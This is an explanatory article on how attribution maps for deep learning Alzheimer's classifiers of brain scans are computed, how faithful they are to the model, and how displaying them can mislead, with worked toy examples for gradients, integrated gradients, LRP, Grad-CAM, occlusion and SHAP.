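# Explaining deep learning diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans: attribution maps, their faithfulness, clinical risks and regulation

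## Alzheimer's diagnosis, brain-scan classifiers and the meaning of an explanation

Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained deep neural networks to sort brain scans into diagnostic groups, most often people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. Such a network, called a classifier, takes in a scan and returns a score for each group, but no explanation. To try to explain the output, researchers compute an attribution map, an image that gives each voxel (the three-dimensional pixel of a brain scan) or brain region a score for its contribution to that output. Many papers call this a heatmap or a saliency map. Laid over the scan in colour, the map looks much like a radiologist's annotation, and a doctor could easily mistake it for one. The central dispute about these maps is whether the coloured regions are the ones the classifier relied on.

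### What the disease does to the brain

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory, thinking and judgement that eventually leaves people unable to carry out simple daily tasks. Two proteins build up abnormally in the brain, amyloid-beta in plaques between neurons and tau in tangles inside them. A definitive diagnosis after death rests on these plaques and tangles, according to the review *Development of Alzheimer's Disease Biomarkers*. Neurons lose their connections and die, and the brain tissue shrinks, usually starting in the medial (inner) temporal lobe. This region contains the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. The protein deposits appear before the symptoms. *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Jack, 2025) describes a continuum that begins with brain changes in people who still feel well.

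Each type of scan shows a different part of this process. Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows anatomy, including the size and shape of the hippocampus, but not amyloid or tau. *Alzheimer's Disease*, a patient guide from two American radiology societies, states that an early MRI scan may look normal, with shrinkage of the temporal and parietal lobes appearing later. Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, and what it shows depends on the tracer. The FDG-PET tracer resembles glucose, so the scan measures metabolism, and regions with failing neurons take up less of the tracer. Amyloid PET and tau PET use tracers that bind to those proteins. Amyloid PET can detect the disease at its earliest measurable stage. Tau PET turns abnormal later but tracks symptoms more closely, so it is mainly used for staging and prognosis, according to the review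 *Exosomal Non-Coding RNAs as Potential Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*.

Most of the classifiers in the research on attribution maps use structural MRI, which shows damage to the brain but not its cause. Diseases other than Alzheimer's also damage the brain. Spichak (2026) reports in *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* that most people who develop dementia have a mix of protein deposits, some of them typical of other dementias.

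### How doctors diagnose it in 2026

For most of the twentieth century, only an autopsy could confirm Alzheimer's disease. Criteria published in 1984 let doctors diagnose "probable" Alzheimer's from symptoms and reserved "definite" for cases confirmed by autopsy, but doctors often ignored this distinction in practice, according to *Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*. No single test is enough, so doctors now combine the accounts of patients and carers with cognitive tests, brain imaging and tests of spinal fluid, as Park (2026) describes in *Who Should Get a Blood Test for Alzheimer's Disease?*.

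Blood tests are the newest part of the pathway, and by September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared four. One of the most recent, Elecsys pTau217, measures a chemically altered form of tau. The FDA cleared it on August 24 to help confirm or exclude amyloid in people with cognitive symptoms, in both primary and specialist care, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026), a US charity. In a study of 2,148 adults, the test agreed with PET in 88% of the participants with cognitive impairment (Psychiatric News, *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults*, 2026).

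The *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025) sets two accuracy thresholds for using such tests in specialist memory clinics. A test with at least 90% sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and 75% specificity (the share of non-cases it rules out) can be used for triage. One that reaches 90% on both can replace amyloid PET or a spinal-fluid test. Many commercial tests do not meet these thresholds, and under the guideline, none can replace a full clinical evaluation.

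Confirming amyloid matters more than it used to because treatment now depends on it. Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that target amyloid in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for lecanemab, revised in July 2026, requires doctors to confirm amyloid before the first dose, and the FDA label for donanemab has the same requirement. The FDA does not name a required test, though the Alzheimer's Association gives amyloid PET and spinal-fluid analysis as examples. Patients on lecanemab also need an MRI before treatment and again after one, two, three and six months, because the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. MRI therefore remains an established part of care, mostly for safety and for ruling out other causes of dementia. Anyone using an MRI classifier to report "Alzheimer's" has to justify that choice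 when a blood test tracks the disease's proteins far more directly.

Experts also disagree about how to define Alzheimer's. The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria define the disease by its biology, so a positive biomarker is enough for a diagnosis even in someone without symptoms. The International Working Group, another panel of experts, would call that person "at risk" and diagnose the disease only when matching symptoms are present. *From clinical judgment to biology*, a clinician's opinion article from April 2026, finds the working group's position more prudent for everyday practice. The review *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* points out that the Association's criteria are not clinical practice guidelines. The disagreement affects the classifiers through their training labels.

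### One scan through a classifier

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with memory complaints has a T1-weighted MRI, the standard anatomical scan, on which fluid looks dark, grey matter grey and white matter bright. Software prepares the scan before a classifier analyses it. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. It reviewed 32 studies and then rebuilt the main classifier designs on public data.

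The software first evens out gradual variations in brightness across the image that come from the scanner (bias field correction). It then aligns the scan to a standard brain, called a template. Linear alignment shifts, rotates and stretches the whole head. Non-linear alignment also warps it locally, so that a given coordinate falls on roughly the same structure in every person. Many pipelines also remove everything outside the brain (skull-stripping). These steps can leave traces that a classifier may pick up. Two of the studies in the review ended with volumes of 100 × 81 × 80 voxels, or 648,000 brightness values per person.

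The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layer slides a small cube of weights across the volume. For a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, the output at position *p* is

*y*(*p*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*(*d*) · *x*(*p* + *d*)),

where *x* holds the brightness values, *w* the 27 weights, *b* a constant, and the sum runs over the 27 offsets *d* within the cube. The weights stay the same at every position, so one cube acts as a detector for one local pattern, such as an edge between fluid and tissue. A layer has many such cubes. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones, usually at a coarser resolution, and so respond to larger shapes. The last layers combine everything into one number for each group, the class score *S*. A final step turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of Alzheimer's is e^*S*(AD) divided by the sum of e^*S*(AD)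 and e^*S*(normal). If the woman's scan gets 2.0 for Alzheimer's and 0.5 for normal, the classifier reports about 82%.

Training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the labelled scans, until the right group tends to get the higher score. This doesn't require the network to use the hippocampus or any other structure a neurologist would look at. Some teams restrict what it can use by giving it only a box around the hippocampus, or only selected slices or patches. A network that takes the whole brain keeps all the spatial information, but it has just one example per person. Even large datasets have only hundreds or thousands of people, while each scan has hundreds of thousands of voxels, so the network can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

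Data leakage, where information from the test scans reaches the training process, may have inflated early accuracy figures. Wen and colleagues found clear or possible leakage in about half of the studies they reviewed. It commonly occurred when different scans or slices of the same person were put in both the training and test sets. Studies without detected leakage distinguished Alzheimer's patients from normal participants with 76% to 91% accuracy, while several with suspected leakage reported 99% or more. In Wen and colleagues' own comparison, CNNs did no better than a much simpler linear method using the same kind of voxel data.

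Newer systems handle harder tasks. Spichak reports that StateViewer, developed at the Mayo Clinic from FDG-PET scans of more than 3,600 people, distinguished between nine types of dementia with 88% accuracy in a 2025 study. Radiologists who received its output were over three times more likely to reach the correct diagnosis.

### What the labels stand for

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, and most Alzheimer's classifiers have been trained on labels from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public research dataset that follows volunteers over years with repeated scans and clinical tests. Its three main groups are cognitively normal participants, who have no measurable impairment, participants with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and participants with Alzheimer's dementia. People with MCI have a measurable decline that does not amount to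 dementia, and not all of them go on to develop it. Wen and colleagues used 330 normal participants, 787 with MCI and 336 with Alzheimer's dementia. For one task, they split the MCI participants by whether they progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. This is closer to what clinicians want to know than whether a classifier can tell healthy people from patients who already have dementia. Studies with no detected data leakage scored between 62% and 80% on this task.

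In ADNI, a physician assigns the label after a series of clinical tests, and in most cases no autopsy has confirmed it. Some participants labelled as having Alzheimer's dementia may have another disease, or several. Some labelled normal may have amyloid in their brains, which would count as Alzheimer's under the 2024 biological criteria. The label also differs between datasets. In OASIS, another public collection, it is based on a single dementia rating scale, and people with MCI count as Alzheimer's cases.

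Researchers often remove doubtful labels as well. Wen and colleagues left out patients and normal participants whose diagnosis changed during follow-up, reasonably judging such diagnoses less reliable. But memory clinics see these ambiguous cases too, so accuracy on the remaining scans probably overstates how well the classifier would do there. The labels also limit what an attribution map can show. At best, the map for the woman's scan marks the features that made it resemble the scans of people whom physicians had diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia, but it cannot show that she has amyloid in her brain.

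### Faithfulness and anatomical agreement

Most attribution maps are post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute after training for a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, distinguishes these from intrinsic methods, which build interpretable parts into the network's design. Because a post-hoc map comes from a separate calculation, it can misrepresent how the classifier reached a diagnosis, even a correct one.

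A map's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its anatomical agreement. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is the degree to which a map shows what the model's output depends on. Anatomical agreement is the degree to which a map highlights regions already known to be affected by the disease. The nearest term in the wider literature is plausibility, which *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four FDA researchers, defines as the match between an explanation and what a human expert would point to. A researcher can measure anatomical agreement without running the model, because the measurement only compares the map with what is known about the disease.

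A program that ignored the classifier and coloured the hippocampus red in every scan would produce maps that agreed very well with the known anatomy of Alzheimer's disease but were not at all faithful to the classifier. The maps would look the same even if the classifier had learned to recognise a scanner artefact at the edge of the image.

An analysis cited by Munroe and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a popular way of computing attribution maps, produces images that do not depend on the network's higher layers or on the labels it learned from. Because the higher layers assemble the final decision, the map can depend little on that decision even when the highlighted anatomy looks sensible.

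An explanation can also be faithful to the model but look implausible. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the image background. A map that highlighted the background would score badly for plausibility, even though it would be correct. It would be especially useful to a developer because it exposes the fault. Lago and colleagues recommend checking plausibility before fidelity, so that only explanations that pass both go on to trials with doctors. This order saves experts' time, but a team that followed it strictly could reject a method because it accurately showed how a flawed model works.

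Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Munroe and colleagues count comparing an explanation with a box drawn around the relevant object as a way to assess fidelity, while Lago and colleagues class the same comparison as a measure of plausibility. Lago and colleagues' classification is better, because the box shows where the object is, and a network may have reached its answer from something else in the picture.

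This confusion matters outside the laboratory because a false explanation that persuades people is the kind most likely to mislead them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, suggests that this may be the worst kind of explanation. *EvalAttAI* (2023) similarly warns that, for image models, attribution maps that look more reasonable to people may misrepresent the features the model uses.

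### Three questions to put to a map

People want different things from an attribution map. Suppose the map for the woman with memory complaints highlights the hippocampus and appears beside her 82% score.

A developer would ask what the model used, and for that question only the map's faithfulness matters. If the map is faithful, the hippocampus drove the score, and the developer can compare that with what the model should be doing. If the map is not faithful, the bright hippocampus gives no information about the model and may hide a fault.

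The patient and her neurologist are more likely to want to know what is wrong in her brain. Even a perfectly faithful map answers this badly, because a classifier needs only enough evidence to separate two groups. If the hippocampus is sufficient, the network may not use a parietal lobe that has shrunk just as much, and a faithful map will leave that lobe blank. A blank region therefore doesn't show that the tissue is healthy. The network can also use anything in the scan that helps it predict the label, so a bright region doesn't prove disease. A radiologist can check whether the hippocampus is small by measuring it.

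Before acting on the score, the neurologist also has to decide whether to believe it. That depends mostly on how often the classifier is right about patients like this one, which no map of a single scan can show. The networks that Wen and colleagues tested generalised to new people similar to those they had trained on, but not to datasets with different entry criteria or demographics. A faithful map can still give good grounds for doubt, for instance if it highlights the skull or the background. It gives much weaker grounds for confidence, because a classifier can rely on the hippocampus and still get the diagnosis wrong.

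## How attribution maps are computed

Attribution methods define a voxel's contribution to a score differently, so two methods can produce different maps for the same scan and classifier even when both are computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace these differences to five choices: how to represent a missing feature, what reference to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to pass back through the network. Every method involves at least one of these choices, though most don't involve all five, and the finished map doesn't show what was chosen.

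### A classifier with two features

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much the definitions matter. It takes in two numbers: *a* for shrinkage of the hippocampus, and *b* for enlargement of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain that widen as tissue disappears. Its score for Alzheimer's is

*f* = max(0, 2*a* + *b* − 1).

Hippocampal shrinkage counts twice as much as ventricular enlargement. The −1 acts as a threshold, which the two together have to exceed before the score rises above zero. A patient with *a* = *b* = 1 gets a score of 2, and the main methods credit the two features like this:

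| Method | What each number measures | Hippocampus | Ventricles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per small change in the feature | 2 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, leaving out paths that lower the score | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the feature's value | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | Share of the rise in score between the reference and the patient | 4/3 | 2/3 |
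| Integrated gradients, reference (0.5, 0) | The same, from a different starting point | 1 | 1 |
| LRP with β = 0 | Share of the score passed back along positive evidence | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when the feature is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | Average effect of adding the feature, over every order of adding | 3/2 | 1/2 |

Grad-CAM is missing from the table because it needs a grid of locations, which this classifier doesn't have.

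### Gradient, guided backpropagation and gradient times input

The simplest map is the gradient. Its value at voxel *i* is

*M*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,

the rate at which the class score *S* changes as the voxel gets slightly brighter. Software computes this for all voxels in a single backward pass through the network. In the small classifier, raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising *b* by 0.01 raises it by 0.01, so the gradient is (2, 1).

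A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. For a patient with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, the gradient is still (2, 1), although the hippocampus has hardly shrunk and adds little to the score. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes gradient-based maps as showing which changes in the voxels would change the outcome most. It contrasts this with the evidence for Alzheimer's in the particular patient, which is what a clinician would want to know.

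Gradients can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, if severe shrinkage has already made a classifier certain, its gradient could be close to zero in the shrunken region. The problem is worse for maps of the probability, which flattens out as it approaches 100%, than for maps of the class score.

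Guided backpropagation changes how the signal travels backwards through the max(0, ·) steps inside the network. An ordinary gradient passes through such a step only if the unit was active for this scan. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the signal arriving from above must be positive:

*R*(lower) = *R*(upper) if the unit was active and *R*(upper) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

If a hidden unit responds to healthy-looking tissue and lowers the Alzheimer's score, the signal passing back through that unit is negative, so guided backpropagation removes the signal. The resulting maps look more focused than plain gradient maps. In the small classifier, the only max step meets both conditions, so the result is (2, 1) again. This is the method criticised earlier for producing images that barely depend on the network's higher layers.

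Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the voxel's value, *M*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. In the small classifier, the products are 2 and 1, which sum to 3 although the score is 2, because the method assigns none of the −1 to either feature. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that the paper evaluating this method gave no strong argument for why it should improve on the plain gradient.

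Because of the multiplication, voxels with values near zero receive almost no attribution, however strongly the score depends on them. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted scan, so its voxels are among these. This is a problem because shrinkage appears as dark fluid where there used to be tissue. If the software has rescaled the brightness values so that zero stands for an average grey, voxels of that grey receive almost no attribution instead.

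### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the flat spots by collecting gradients along a whole path. Researchers first choose a reference image *x*′ to stand for "nothing present", often called a baseline. The software blends it step by step into the patient's scan *x*, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies each average by the difference between scan and reference at that voxel:

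*M*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the scan. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 blends approximates the integral.

In the small classifier, with (0, 0) as the starting point, each blend has *a* = *b* = α and a score of max(0, 3α − 1). For the first third of the path, the evidence is below the threshold and both gradients are zero. For the remaining two thirds, the gradients are 2 and 1, so their averages over the whole path are 4/3 and 2/3. Both differences are 1, so the attributions are also 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the full score of 2.

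Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the scan's score minus the reference's score. With too few blends, the sum doesn't match this difference, so developers can easily check their calculation by comparing the two. But completeness doesn't make a map faithful. The split (0, 2) would also be complete, and a theorem discussed later limits what attributions of this kind can reveal about a model.

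### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the input voxels. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units below that fed into it. Under the conservation rule, the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next.

The basic version splits relevance in proportion to *z*ᵢⱼ, the input that unit *i* supplied to unit *j* (its activation times the weight between them):

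*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the relevance becomes extremely large. One remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. According to Sarpong and Commey, this version gives the same map as gradient times input in networks that use max(0, ·) steps and no constant terms.

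The Alzheimer's studies by Böhle and colleagues and by Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs*, use another remedy, the β-rule, which treats positive inputs *z*⁺ and negative inputs *z*⁻ separately:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [(1 + β) · *z*⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*⁺ₖⱼ − β · *z*⁻ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*⁻ₖⱼ] · *R*ⱼ.

With β = 0, only positive evidence receives relevance. In the small classifier, the hippocampus contributed 2 and the ventricles 1, so they receive two thirds and one third of the score of 2, or 4/3 and 2/3. Integrated gradients gives the same result with a baseline of (0, 0), but the two methods can differ on other examples.

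To see what β does, suppose the −1 comes from a third feature instead of a constant, such as a healthy-looking parietal lobe with a weight of −1 and a value of 1. The score is still 2. With β = 0, the parietal lobe gets 0, so the map doesn't show the evidence against Alzheimer's. With β = 1, the three features get 8/3, 4/3 and −2. With β = 4, they get about 6.7, 3.3 and −8. Each set adds up to 2, so the conservation rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

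Böhle and colleagues chose β = 0 because early Alzheimer's damage can be very local, and higher values may penalise small damaged structures surrounded by healthy ones. A unit in a late layer of a deep network covers a large area of the scan. At higher values of β, healthy tissue in that area reduces the relevance of damaged tissue next to it, which makes the map sparser. Eitel and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, set β to 4 because they found it worked well in practice. They didn't define "working well", so a reader can't tell whether this value made the maps more faithful or just tidier.

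LRP's attributions also depend on how a network computes its output, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a basic flaw. The small classifier could compute 3*a* + *b* in one hidden unit and *a* in another, then subtract the second and 1 from the first. Its scores would stay the same for all non-negative inputs. But LRP with β = 0 would now send the whole score back through the first hidden unit and split it 3 to 1, giving the hippocampus 3/2 and the ventricles 1/2. Integrated gradients would still give 4/3 and 2/3, because it uses only gradients of the overall function.

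### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) doesn't trace the score all the way back to the voxels. It stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, where the network has reduced the scan to a coarse grid of cells. Each channel *k* of that layer holds an activation *A*ₖ(*u*) for every cell *u*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation.
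2. Average these gradients over all *N* cells of each channel to get one weight per channel, *w*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵤ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*).
3. Add up the channels using these weights and set negative results to zero, *M*(*u*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*)).
4. Enlarge the coarse map to the size of the scan.

The map is meant to show where the network found the patterns that raised the score. Enlarging it produces smooth, connected patches of colour that people find easier to read than a scattered gradient map. But the smoothness comes from interpolation, so the detail within a patch isn't real.

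Grad-CAM's coarse resolution is a serious limitation for Alzheimer's disease. The network that Böhle and colleagues trained takes in scans with 1 mm voxels and shrinks them by factors of 2, 3 and 2 before the last convolution. A Grad-CAM map computed from that layer would have cells about 12 mm on each side, or 1.7 cubic centimetres in volume. A healthy hippocampus is roughly 3 cubic centimetres, about the volume of two cells, so few if any cells would contain hippocampus alone. Its neighbours include the amygdala and part of the ventricles, which also change in Alzheimer's disease.

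If shrinkage *a* and enlargement *b* were two channels in a single cell, Grad-CAM would give that cell 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and couldn't separate them. A bright patch over the medial temporal lobe could therefore come equally from a classifier that uses the hippocampus or from one that uses only the fluid beside it. Researchers can choose an earlier layer with smaller cells, but its patterns are simpler and further from the final decision. *Unlocking Neural Transparency* (2025), an Alzheimer's study, shows maps taken after the third convolutional block of its 3D network.

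### Occlusion of patches and brain regions

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand because it needs no gradients. Software covers part of the scan, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

*M*(*P*) = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with patch *P* replaced).

It then moves the patch and repeats. In the small classifier, setting *a* to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0, and setting *b* to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. These drops of 2 and 1 again add up to more than the score, because the last unit of evidence depends on both features being present.

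An occlusion map can also miss regions that determine the score. Suppose a classifier's score depended only on whichever hippocampus had shrunk more, and shrinkage was equal to 1 on both sides. Covering one side would not change the score, because the other side would still be at 1, so the map would be blank at both hippocampi. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn more generally that occlusion can miss a combination of voxels that no single patch covers.

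Patch size also affects the map, because covering a single voxel is not enough to remove a pattern, while a large patch blurs its location. Larger patches require less computation. A scan of 648,000 voxels needs 648,000 runs of the classifier if the software covers one voxel at a time, but only about 650 if it covers non-overlapping cubes ten voxels wide.

Many neuroimaging studies instead remove whole regions defined by a brain atlas, such as the left hippocampus. This produces less scattered maps and gives a score for each structure that a neurologist would recognise. However, the map can only highlight whole atlas regions. If the classifier uses a strip of tissue along the border between two regions, the map will highlight one or both regions rather than the strip itself. Large regions also tend to score higher, because removing more of the brain usually changes the classifier's output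 more.

Replacing a patch of the brain with black or grey makes the scan unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing tissue mattered. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a variant that swaps in the same patch from another person's aligned scan, which keeps each patch realistic but leaves seams at the edges.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule for dividing the earnings of a team fairly among its members. It adds features to a reference one at a time, records how much each raises the score when it joins, and averages over every possible order of joining. For feature *i* among *N* features,

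φᵢ = Σ |*T*|! (*N* − |*T*| − 1)! / *N*! · [*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)],

where the sum runs over every set *T* of the other features, |*T*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*T*) is the score when only the features in *T* are present.

In the small classifier, the two regions can be added in two orders. If the hippocampus is added first, the score goes from 0 to 1, and the ventricles then raise it to 2. If the ventricles are added first, the score stays at 0, and the hippocampus then raises it by 2. The hippocampus therefore averages 3/2 and the ventricles 1/2. These add up to the full score of 2, as with integrated gradients, but the split is different. In a similar case, Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one split over the other.

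An exact calculation is impossible for scans because there are too many sets. Software therefore groups voxels into regions, but even an atlas with only 95 regions gives about 4 × 10²⁸ sets, so the software samples some of them.

Versions of SHAP also differ in how they treat an absent feature. One replaces it with a reference value, as in the calculation above. Another fills in the value expected from the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two give the same result only when the features are independent of each other, which brain measurements rarely are. If shrinkage and enlargement always had the same value in the training population, the second version would credit both equally whatever their weights, even if the classifier ignored the ventricles. This version may be useful for studying what a feature reveals about the diagnosis, but the first is better for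 finding out what the classifier used.

### What could stand for "nothing present" in a brain

Integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all compare the scan with a version of it in which features are missing. The choice of that version can change the conclusion, even for the same patient and classifier. In the small classifier, (0, 0) represents a brain with no shrinkage and no enlargement. Suppose that a healthy person of the patient's age already has *a* = 0.5. Starting from (0.5, 0), the evidence never drops below the threshold on the way to (1, 1), so the gradients are 2 and 1 along the whole path. The hippocampus value now changes by only 0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The ventricles get 1 × 1 = 1, so the hippocampus no longer has the larger attribution.

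Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the reference has a score near zero. Both of these references score exactly zero, so this check doesn't help choose between them. One is for comparing the scan with an ideal brain, and the other is for comparing it with a typical brain for the patient's age. A neurologist would usually care more about the second comparison.

The most common reference in image analysis is a black image. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* (2024) uses one for its MRI scans, a volume filled with zeros. This reference is easy to reproduce and requires no scans from other patients. But the first factor in the formula is the difference between scan and reference, and dark fluid barely differs from black. Integrated gradients with a black reference therefore assigns too little attribution to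 enlarged ventricles, as gradient times input does. The path also passes through a series of dim brain images unlike those used to train the classifier.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that a medical reference should contain no evidence of the disease that the classifier can detect, look like a plausible scan, and stay close to the patient's own scan. They compared references on three kinds of medical image, including brain MRI with tumours. With a black reference, 65% of the attribution fell outside the tumour that experts had outlined. The share was 75% with a single random normal scan, 81% with a blurred copy of the patient's scan, and 83% with an average of all normal scans. The best results, 60% to 61%, came from artificially generated healthy versions of each patient's scan, a technique covered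 later.

These figures measure anatomical agreement, not faithfulness. A black reference suits the tumours, which were mostly bright, but it would probably work less well for Alzheimer's, because shrinkage is dark on a T1-weighted scan.

The reference can instead be an average healthy brain, and *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) suggests using the average of all healthy participants when classifying disorders. However, an average of structural scans is blurred because the folds of the cortex differ from person to person, even after alignment. Part of the map will therefore reflect the difference in sharpness between the individual scan and the average.

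A matched control is a real scan of a healthy person of similar age, sex and head size, ideally from the same type of scanner. It is sharp and plausible, but the healthy person's brain has different folds from the patient's, and the map may highlight those differences too. Averaging the maps from several matched controls reduces this problem. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) similarly uses tumour-free patches as the reference for microscope slides with tumour.

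The closest reference for a patient's scan is an earlier scan of the same person. In *Brain-PACE*, Maddox, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the time between two scans of one person from changes in the brain. For their maps, they used the earlier scan as the reference and blended it into the later one in 30 steps. Voxels that hadn't changed received an attribution of exactly zero. This design is sensible for measuring change, but few patients at a memory clinic have an earlier research-quality scan.

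A closely matched reference can also hide faults in a classifier. If the patient's scan and the reference contain the same scanner artefact, the difference between them is zero at those voxels, and the map will be blank there even if the classifier relies on the artefact. A black reference would let a bright artefact show up. A developer looking for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label without being signs of disease, therefore has reason to try several references. A map for a clinician should use a reference that represents a healthy person like the patient.

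Agreement between attribution methods is less reassuring than it seems when the methods share a reference. *MAC-Net* (2026), a study of functional brain scans, found that integrated gradients, gradient times input and the related method DeepLIFT ranked features almost identically, and rightly warned that this didn't show the rankings were biologically valid. All three used gradients of the same model and a reference of zero.

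### How numbers become colours

An attribution map starts as hundreds of thousands of positive and negative numbers. Before displaying it, researchers usually rescale the numbers, cut off part of their range and choose colours. These steps can change the impression the map gives as much as the choice of attribution method does.

The threshold used to display an attribution map determines how much of the brain is coloured. If the software colours everything above a map's own 90th percentile, a scan of 648,000 voxels will always have 64,800 coloured voxels, however strong or weak the evidence behind the classifier's output. Böhle and colleagues avoided this by basing their colour scale on the average map of the Alzheimer's patients. For individual patients, they left values below the 90th percentile of that average map transparent and gave everything above its 99.5th percentile the brightest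 colour. On a shared scale, a healthy person's map can show little or no colour, as it should if there is little evidence. The cut-off still hides weak contributions spread over a large area, even if together they outweigh a bright spot.

Rescaling each map separately removes information about how strong the attributions were. Maddox and colleagues divided every map by the sum of its absolute values so that each pair of scans counted equally, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) normalises its brain maps in a similar way. In the small classifier, a patient with *a* = *b* = 0.34 has a score of just 0.02. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) still divides this score 2 to 1, so after rescaling, the patient's map is identical to that of the patient with a score of 2. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing patterns across a group, but it is misleading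 when the map is shown beside an individual's diagnosis.

Attribution maps often lose the sign of each value as well. Grad-CAM's formula removes negative values. Other maps show absolute values, so evidence for and against Alzheimer's has the same colour. Maddox and colleagues averaged their signed maps before taking absolute values, so a voxel with +1 in one person and −1 in another would average to zero. Taking absolute values first would have made that voxel bright. They also smoothed the result over 2 mm and analysed only connected clusters above a threshold, which makes the pattern easier to describe and removes isolated voxels.

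Many published figures show maps averaged over a group, which reduces noise but may produce a map that doesn't resemble any individual patient's. Böhle and colleagues picked out the two patients with the most dissimilar LRP maps among those whom the classifier labelled as Alzheimer's with a score above 90%. Temporal regions including the hippocampus contributed most in one patient, while frontal areas and the superior temporal gyrus contributed most in the other. An average of the two maps would suggest that the classifier always uses both areas.

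Summarising a map by brain region involves a similar choice, because adding up all the values in a region favours large regions. A region ten times the size of the hippocampus would have twice its total even if its average attribution per voxel were only a fifth as high. Some of the Alzheimer's studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed reported such sums, while another also used the mean per voxel to correct for size. Böhle and colleagues calculated both, along with a third measure that divides a region's total by the average total in healthy people. This ratio was unstable at higher values of β, probably because healthy people's maps then contained so little relevance that the divisor was close to zero.

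When a paper prints individual maps instead, researchers have to choose which participants to show. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026), which uses SHAP and integrated gradients, acknowledges that its visual analysis rests on representative cases and doesn't measure how similar the maps are across all participants. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether the classifier's maps typically highlight the hippocampus or do so only for the scans in the figure.

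## Comparing the maps with the known anatomy of Alzheimer's disease

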